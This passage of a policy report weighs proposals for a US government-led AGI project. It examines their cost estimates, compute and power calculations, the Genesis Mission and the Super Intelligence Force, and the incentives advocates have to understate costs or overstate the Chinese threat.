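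Readers of a cost estimate need to know which arrangement it assumes. If private investors paid for most of a joint venture, the government's share could look modest even though the total was enormous. The Department of Energy's figure for the Super Collider understated the total in this way.

### What the advocates promise

The table covers the four American proposals.

| Proposal | Cost | Timetable | Promised benefit | Risks discussed |
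|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | "trillions" for chips and power | Project under way by 2027 or 2028, superintelligence by 2030 | Military lead over authoritarian states, with civilian uses later | Theft, loss of control, government incompetence |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | None given | None given | American lead in AGI | None in the recommendation |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | "significantly more" than $300bn a year | Construction may need to start within months, no completion date | Decisive advantage over adversaries, economic gains | Spying, sabotage, escalation, loss of control, abuse of power |
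| Chessen and Martell, 2025 | No budget, but a comparison with Apollo at $100bn a year | None given | Better education, health care, government and cyber defence | Public distrust, race with China, accidents |

Aschenbrenner expects the project to need a trillion-dollar computing cluster and hundreds of millions of chips. He compares the response he foresees to the one at the start of the Covid pandemic, when Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. He does not break down the cost by year or between chips, power stations and staff. A trillion dollars in a single year would be about 3.3 percent of American GDP, roughly eight times the share spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

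Aschenbrenner's essay both predicts a government project and recommends one. He calls his main claim descriptive, and a forecaster needs less detail than a promoter who wants money. But he also argues that a government project is the only sane option.

Harris and Harris base their figure on the roughly $300 billion that the largest cloud companies were likely to spend on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That amount equals almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending. They add that a national project would also need to pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. This gives a minimum cost but no maximum. Projects costing $350 billion and $900 billion a year would both fit the description, so nobody could later measure a cost overrun against it.

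They doubt that the government could afford the whole project and suggest that private investors keep funding the development of more capable AI in return for profits from any models the project could sell safely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, but they do not estimate its share. They also want Congress to provide money that does not expire at the end of each fiscal year. They acknowledge that Congress would give up some of its power over the budget. It would have fewer chances to stop a failing project the way it stopped the Super Collider.

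Chessen and Martell mention $100 billion a year only to show how large the Manhattan Project and Apollo were. Besides building AGI, their own programme would help schools and small businesses use AI, fund neglected lines of research, test AI for safety, build a national data system and rapidly expand energy production, including nuclear power. They also expect that training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027, which would use up a whole year's budget at the level they mention.

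A European plan is more specific about money. In January 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, a figure auditors could compare with later spending. The average of €10 billion to €12 billion a year is about a tenth of what the United States would spend annually on a project with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. The laboratory would be public and would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, so the plan is less explicitly a race to AGI than the American proposals.

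### Dates, benefits and the chance of failure

Aschenbrenner is the only one of the American advocates to give dates for results. He expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site by 2028 at the latest. He thinks AI systems will be automating AI research by 2028 or 2029, greatly speeding up progress, and that superintelligence will follow by 2030. He accepts that the details depend on when officials and scientists agree about the danger, but he does not give alternative dates with probabilities, whereas Vannevar Bush did for the atomic bomb in December 1942.

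The timetable in Harris and Harris conflicts with the project's security goals. In early 2025, many people in Silicon Valley believed that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. If they were right, Harris and Harris wrote, the United States might need to start building a secure data centre within months. But American data centres depend on Chinese components that spies could tamper with, and moving production of those components to the United States would take years. A project that started immediately would therefore have to accept some of the security risks it was supposed to remove.

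None of the four American proposals puts a monetary value on the benefits or a probability on achieving them, so a funder cannot calculate a benefit-cost ratio. An estimate of the benefits would also have to account for what private companies would do without the project. Suppose that AGI would be worth $1 trillion a year to the country, that companies would build it by 2032, and that a state-led project would build it by 2030. Building it two years earlier would gain the country $2 trillion, however long AGI remained in use. Better security or safety could add to that gain, but crediting the project with the whole value of AGI would greatly overstate the benefit.

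The project could also do more harm than good. Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence may be impossible to control. They want a national project to watch for signs of this and to make progress on control before it builds the most powerful systems. They also want better intelligence about China, so that the United States could decide against building superintelligence without fearing that China was about to build it. A project that spent hundreds of billions of dollars and then stopped because superintelligence could not be controlled might have made the right decision at every stage, but it would have delivered none of the economic benefits that helped to justify it.

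Aschenbrenner is not confident that the government would handle the dangers well, but he argues that private companies would handle them worse, because commercial competition would push them to cut corners and their security is too weak to stop Chinese theft. Chessen and Martell worry that a secretive government project could provoke a race with China that the United States might lose, because China builds power stations and other infrastructure much faster.

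### How much computing a national project could buy

Berg and Ho (2025) replace the advocates' rough sums with a calculation in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published in July through Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They assumed that the US government would start the project, combine the computing power of private companies and spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today. NASA's spending during Apollo peaked at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. Chessen and Martell's figure for Apollo is about half as large, perhaps because they used a typical year rather than the peak.

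Researchers measure the size of a training run, the process that creates an AI model, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. Berg and Ho estimated in two ways how large a run the project could manage. The first starts from the budget:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on computing hardware.
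2. In the first year, a dollar of hardware can do 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. This improves by 30 percent a year, so the three years together buy 3.99 times as much computing power as the first year alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.69).
3. The total is 0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
4. The project uses this hardware for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of its maximum speed. Less precise arithmetic then doubles the number of operations.

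The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project would buy half as many.

The second method starts from the sales of Nvidia, the company that makes most AI chips. Berg and Ho projected that American buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on its hardware if sales kept growing. A project that got most of this hardware would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2022. They calculated that these could perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. With the first method's assumptions about speed and precision, the same chips would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹, which is closer to Berg and Ho's main estimate of 2 × 10²⁹.

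A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be about 500 times the size of the largest before July 2025 and nearly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Berg and Ho thought a national project could complete it by the end of 2027, about two years sooner than if existing trends continued.

Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its own orders filled first. Berg and Ho put the cost of the power plants at about $8 billion, roughly 1 percent of the $732 billion that the project would spend in three years.

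The power estimate is less certain than it looks. Running 27 million chips would take about 38 gigawatts, including cooling, if each used as much power as an H100. Berg and Ho reached a much lower figure by assuming that newer chips would be more efficient and would run at 40 percent of their maximum speed. But a chip at that speed can still draw much more than 40 percent of its maximum power. If Berg and Ho reduced the power in proportion to the speed, the project could need as much as 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned gas capacity.

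### What the calculation leaves out

Berg and Ho assume that the project would have plenty of money and political support. They name several things that could make their result too optimistic. A war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, might prompt the government to start the project but could also cut off the chip supply. A project this large could also raise chip prices. Researchers would need time for smaller experiments before they risked a very large training run, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had already taken longer and needed more work than expected.

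Because the calculation starts from a fixed budget, these problems could reduce the computing the project gets without causing a cost overrun. If heavy demand made chips 50 percent more expensive, $732 billion would buy a third less computing, and the run in the first method would shrink from 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations to 0.8 × 10²⁹. Officials could report that the project was within budget while it delivered much less than they had promised. A delay would be easier to see. It would also cost money, because chips lose value quickly as better ones come out.

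Security could take much of the budget. The first method leaves 20 percent, or about $49 billion a year, for everything except computing hardware. Harris and Harris want constant checks on staff, a large effort to control the AI, and new data centres designed to resist spies and saboteurs. They do not estimate what these measures would cost, so it is unclear whether 20 percent would be enough.

The largest uncertainty is whether the computing would produce AGI. Berg and Ho estimated how many operations a project could perform, but did not claim that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be AGI. More computing has generally produced more capable AI, but no formula gives the amount that AGI needs. Similarly, the atomic bomb's planners did not know in 1941 how much uranium a bomb would need.

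The date in the calculation has also slipped. In December 2026 the United States still has no project of the kind that Berg and Ho described. Three years of spending starting in January 2027 would end in December 2029. The government could save time by taking over chips that companies had already bought, but these are spread among many data centres, and the power estimate assumes that the project would use them all in one place.

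### Private spending in 2026

Private companies now spend on the scale of the historical programmes. Harris and Harris expected cloud companies to invest $300 billion in 2025, already more than Apollo's peak share of GDP would be today. In November 2026 Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres. At that rate, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data centre equipment a year worldwide. The Apollo-sized project would spend less than half as much on hardware, $195 billion a year.

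An Apollo-sized budget would therefore no longer put a government project far ahead of private companies. The project's main advantage would come from combining resources that are now divided among competitors. Berg and Ho estimated that combining them would give the largest training run four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year, even without much other help from the government.

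Combining existing chips would cost more than a government budget would show, because companies already use many of those chips to serve customers and train their own models. If the government took the chips, the companies and their customers would lose out. An honest estimate of the project's cost would include that loss, whether or not the government compensated anyone for it.

### The Genesis Mission

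The Genesis Mission, funded by the American government, applies AI to science and is not meant to build AGI. President Donald Trump created it by an executive order on 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration compared its scale with that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

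The Genesis Mission's funding is too small to support that comparison. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. Even if the agencies spent $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4 percent of the $122 billion that matches the Manhattan Project's peak. Companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million of support, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

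On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 research projects, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. The projects' subjects include nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and fusion. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply.

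The 278 projects account for only a small part of the $5 billion. The department selected them through a $293 million call for applications, announced in *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*. That would average about $1 million per project. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw it.

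The department says the mission is designed to double America's scientific productivity. This promise would be hard to check, since scientists have no agreed measure of productivity. The number of published papers, for example, could rise sharply just because AI had made papers easier to write.

The mission could still make a later AGI project easier to start. It gives researchers access to private companies' AI models and the national laboratories' supercomputers. It also gives the Department of Energy more experience working with AI companies. Harris and Harris thought the department was the most suitable agency to oversee a superintelligence project.

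### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the federal government's efforts so that the United States keeps its lead and Americans benefit, according to his statement in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Its name sounds closer to what Aschenbrenner predicted, but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains.

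Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

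The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started the 120-day period, so its work should end around 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of AI models.

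*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. Michael is to set up a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. Clayton will help run a working group on a voluntary safety agreement that the heads of AI companies signed in September.

The White House has announced no budget for the task force and has not asked it to build AI or buy computing power. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race for super intelligence, but the programmes it promotes are the Genesis Mission and several education schemes.

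Aschenbrenner expected officials to start asking in 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, so his forecast could still come true. For now, the administration is relying mainly on companies to police themselves. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Kupor said AI regulation could be divided among existing agencies, though he thought it was too early to know what the group would recommend.

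## Whether advocates of a state-led AGI project have reason to understate costs and risks

As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet asked Congress to fund an AGI project with a detailed budget, so there is no estimate to compare with a result. We can still compare the position of the people who would make that estimate with that of railway and tram promoters. Five conditions favoured misstatement in the earlier cases: projects competed for public money, the people making the estimates stood to gain, the costs fell on others, errors took years to appear, and there were no similar projects for comparison.

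### Five conditions that favour misstatement

Competition for public money has begun, though little money is available yet. On 19 September 2026, two weeks before he announced the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump said he was forming an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force. He offered few details about its mission or authority, as Graham (2026) reported in *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* Others soon suggested what it should do. According to Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump Announces New "AI Force"*, the president's science adviser wanted someone at the White House to coordinate AI policy. An analyst at a hawkish think tank saw a way to build up expertise in the Defense Department, and the founder of a chip startup wanted AI defence work to go through classified contracts. None of them had a cost estimate to understate, because the AI Force had no budget,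 but that would change once Congress had a fixed sum to divide.

The second condition holds in part. Berg and Ho calculated the project's size but did not advocate it. But AI companies know more than anyone else about what their next models will cost and do, and they would probably win the contracts. Some advice to the government has also come from people with commercial ties. Jacob Helberg sat on the US-China Commission when it recommended the project, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists him as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI to militaries.

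Taxpayers would cover the cost overruns on a government project, as they do for most railways. AI companies and their investors now lose their own money when a data centre earns less than expected, so a state project could move some of that risk to the public. The physical dangers are shared more evenly, because the builders of a superintelligent system would suffer along with everyone else if people lost control of it. That gives them a reason to be careful that railway promoters don't have, but it may not be enough. Someone who expects a large share of the gains and an ordinary share of the harm will accept more risk than the public would.

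A wrong forecast of when AGI will arrive would be exposed fairly soon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Trump before his second inauguration that the industry would achieve AGI during his term, according to The Japan Times (2025). That term ends in January 2029, long before a railway approved at the same time would open. But AGI has no agreed test, so officials could declare success early. Other errors could stay hidden for longer. A government might never learn how far behind a rival had been, and might discover only once it was too late that it had underestimated the danger of losing control.

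The last condition clearly holds for AGI itself, which nobody has built. In *Laughable Madness*, the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson points out that the Manhattan Project rested on well-tested physics, while no comparable theory of intelligence exists. He compares an AGI project to alchemy and predicts that its managers would redefine their terms to hide unmet promises. Thórisson favours a different approach to AI, and models have improved far more than he expected since he wrote in 2024, but he is still right that the theory is missing. Hardware costs are easier to forecast, because companies have bought AI chips and built data centres for years.

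### Who would gain and who would lose

Knowing who would benefit from a claim helps a funder decide whose figures to check, but it is not evidence that anyone has misstated the claim. Most of the groups involved could gain or lose from a state project, depending on how the government set it up.

| Group | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Government departments and laboratories | Larger budgets, more authority | Control of the work, if another agency got it |
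| AI companies | Contracts, priority for chips and power | Control of their models, commercial customers |
| Chip makers | A very large buyer | Sales abroad, if export rules tightened |
| Consultancies and defence contractors | Advisory and security work | Existing contracts, if money moved to the project |
| Investors in AI | Higher demand for chips and power | Profits, if the government took over companies |
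| Researchers with other approaches | Some funding | Most funding, if one method dominated |

The closest thing to a documented misstatement is Altman's claim that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". The New Yorker reported in 2026 that he had repeatedly told American intelligence officials this, beginning in 2017, and had said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied that he had "heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme and that one official concluded the claim was a sales pitch. The story depends on what officials told reporters, and Altman may have believed a rumour. He was also seeking money for his own company, not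 advocating a state-led project.

Other companies have used rivalry with China to support requests for public money or lighter rules. Palantir and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI models, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. According to Transformer, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The consultancy Booz Allen sponsored an article describing competition with China as at least as consequential as the space race. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and in connection with every proposal.

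Companies can use the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter limits on chip exports to keep China behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called such limits "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Each position suits the company that holds it, but they cannot both be right about how America can stay ahead.

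Aschenbrenner stands to gain if governments spend more on AI. He published his essay in June 2024 and the next month started a hedge fund that invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reports that the fund fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion in July 2026, when chip shares dropped and it had to sell investments it had made with borrowed money. It later rebuilt a substantial AI portfolio, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. However, Aschenbrenner wrote the essay before the fund existed, and people who bet heavily on a forecast usually believe it.

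Opponents have interests of their own. One industry representative objected that the AI Force would use the Pentagon to try to dominate AI rather than regulate it through civilian agencies. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. A government takeover of their most advanced work could make those shares worth less. Transformer, the outlet that reported on these interests, also has one. It discloses that its main funder is a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

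American law deals with some of these conflicts. Curi notes that part-time government advisers may not take a substantial part in decisions that affect their own finances. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI in that role until March 2026, sold some of his holdings because of this rule. The law does not cover people who try to influence the government from outside by writing essays, funding think tanks or buying advertisements.

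### Overstating the rival

Advocates who justify a project by citing a rival don't need to understate its cost, because they can overstate the threat instead. Suppose an AGI project costs $700 billion, and losing the race would cost the country $5 trillion. A rival has a 10 percent chance of winning if the government does nothing, and the project would halve that chance. The expected benefit is 5 percent of $5 trillion, or $250 billion, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 0.36. If advocates instead put the rival's chance at 40 percent, the benefit rises to $1 trillion and the ratio to 1.43. Reviewers who checked only the cost estimate would miss the exaggeration, because that estimate is accurate.

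The United States made an error of this kind in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials came to fear that it would soon have hundreds of such missiles. The Air Force gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, and it had the most to gain from them because it wanted money for its own missiles and bombers. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the United States was ahead. Many people who warned of the gap were probably sincere, since nobody had good evidence until the photographs arrived.

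Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see a similar pattern in AI. They write that much of the lobbying about a race comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and an interest in competitive policies. They think some of those lobbying believe what they say, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

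The public evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI but has not organised a national race to AGI. Its main AI strategy, AI+, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has even loosened some limits on selling advanced chips to China. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

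There is also evidence against the critics' view. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, though Transformer considers the wording cautious. A government could also keep a project out of its published plans, as Roosevelt did with the Manhattan Project. The critics are not independent of one another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has called the race a "dangerous fiction", co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work. Their evidence makes a Chinese Manhattan Project unlikely, but it doesn't show what China would do if the United States started one.

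A false belief that a rival is racing to build AGI can start a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes this as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. If it thinks the rival has a 60 percent chance of holding back, restraint is worth 2.8 on average (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) and racing 2.6. If it puts the chance at 40 percent, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. Modestly exaggerating the chance that the rival will race can therefore make racing look like the better choice, and once one country races, the other has good reason to follow.

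### Whether advocates understate the dangers

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. Advocates such as Aschenbrenner say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In that case:

- A rival that saw such a system coming might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished.
- A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, if people lost control of it.
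- The officials or executives who controlled it would have enormous power at home, and the haste and secrecy of a race would keep the public from having a say.

This objection is strong against anyone who accepts the military argument and ignores the dangers. It is weaker against an advocate who expects AGI to spread gradually through the economy, because rivals would then have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

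Leaving out a danger can make a bad project look worthwhile. In the earlier example, advocates who put the rival's chance at 40 percent arrived at a ratio of 1.43. Suppose they are right about the rival, but the project's haste adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion. That is an expected loss of $500 billion, which reduces the expected benefit from $1 trillion to $500 billion and the ratio to 0.71.

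Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A review they also quote found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large threat to humanity's existence or that it poses none. An advocate's low estimate of the risk might be wrong, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that it was too low, let alone that the advocate had understated the risk deliberately.

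Fear of losing may also lead officials to accept risks they would otherwise reject. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that officials in a race might tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI. People who warn about China do not necessarily play down the danger of racing. Schmidt had chaired a national commission that warned of China's progress in AI, and Wang, who then ran Scale AI, had paid for a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War", yet the paper opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

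The charge of ignoring danger fits the US-China Commission best, because its recommendation does not discuss any. Harris and Harris, like Aschenbrenner, make theft and loss of control central to their case for government involvement. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to slow down once it was ahead. They have some reason to doubt that it would slow down. When Trump announced the AI Force, he called the fear that superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax and ruled out a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. If Rendall and colleagues are right, Aschenbrenner describes the danger frankly but is too optimistic about how officials would respond.

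Concentrated power is a concern with or without a state project. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A single executive can decide to release a model that other people might use to harm millions. Gibbons wants to give the government room and time to deal with such threats. Her argument supports more public oversight, but not necessarily government ownership of the most powerful model, which could give one president control of both that model and nuclear weapons.

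### Evidence against the charge

The American proposals mention costs of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or trillions in all, unlike the low estimates that won approval for the Channel Tunnel and the Edinburgh trams. Such high figures are poor evidence of understated costs, since a promoter who wanted to slip a project past Congress would be unlikely to start with them. They do not prove that the advocates are disinterested, because a high figure is less of a handicap when the audience fears a rival, and companies that sell chips or electricity might welcome it. The main American proposals also contain no definite estimate that anyone could have falsified.

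The heads of the leading companies have also asked for slower development, although a race would seem to benefit them. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Axios reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. In his Financial Times column *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) describes the immediate suspicion that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were spreading alarm to get regulations that would protect their position. That suspicion may be right, but if calls for speed and calls for caution both count as signs of self-interest, no one can tell from the companies' interests which of their statements are false.

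Recent forecasts of AI progress have often been too late, which is some reason to doubt that early dates for AGI reflect the planning fallacy. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical AI expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and forecasters with strong records expected it in 2035. It happened in 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, made the group's own dates much earlier. All its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

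The founders of AI repeatedly predicted human-level machines or a chess champion within a few years, but neither existed in 1986, as Thórisson recalls. Forecasters in the 1960s predicted advances far too early and many in the 2020s predicted them too late, so a correction to AGI dates based on past errors would depend on which period the forecaster chose. The AI Futures Project's change is also a revised forecast that only events can confirm.

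Faster progress may not strengthen the case for a state project. If private companies are about to build AGI anyway, a state project would bring it only a little sooner, and the government might not be able to set one up before they finished. The case would then rest on security and safety, which are harder to put into a benefit-cost ratio.

### Safeguards that could carry over

Norway's outside reviews would be the easiest to copy. The Treasury or Congress could choose reviewers with no prospect of later contracts to make their own estimate of the project's cost and compare the project with at least two real alternatives, such as strict security rules for private companies or an agreement with China to limit development. The missile gap suggests that the reviewers should also check the evidence about the rival, and that agencies that would receive money from the project should not have the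 final say on that evidence.

An uplift would be harder to calculate because there are few similar projects. Reviewers could base the uplift for buildings and hardware on the record of data centres, and use a much wider range for everything else. They could also require managers to commit to a test for AGI before the money is approved, so that nobody could change the goal later. A rule like the one for American weapons programmes could force a fresh decision if costs rose past a threshold, or if the project failed a safety test.

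Cost reviewers could not judge whether a model was safe. AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access to do this. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A state project could do the same, preferably with evaluators who report to Congress as well as to the project's director.

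Secrecy would weaken all of these safeguards. Most members of Congress could not question the cost of the atomic bomb because they did not know it was being built. Classifying an AGI project could likewise limit who reviewed its costs, stop evaluators from publishing and keep the evidence about China from people who could challenge it. Outside researchers would also find it hard to warn of dangers they were not allowed to study.

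Some secrecy would be necessary, because thieves could copy a finished model much more easily than a bomb factory. But Katzke and Futerman think a project of this size would probably be impossible to hide from other governments. Secrecy might therefore do more to keep American auditors and voters uninformed than to keep China from noticing the project. The Defense Department published the cost of the Sentinel missile and the main reasons for its overrun without revealing how to build the missile. An AGI project could similarly publish its budget, timetable and the evaluators' main conclusions, while only reviewers with security clearance would see the designs and the intelligence about rivals.
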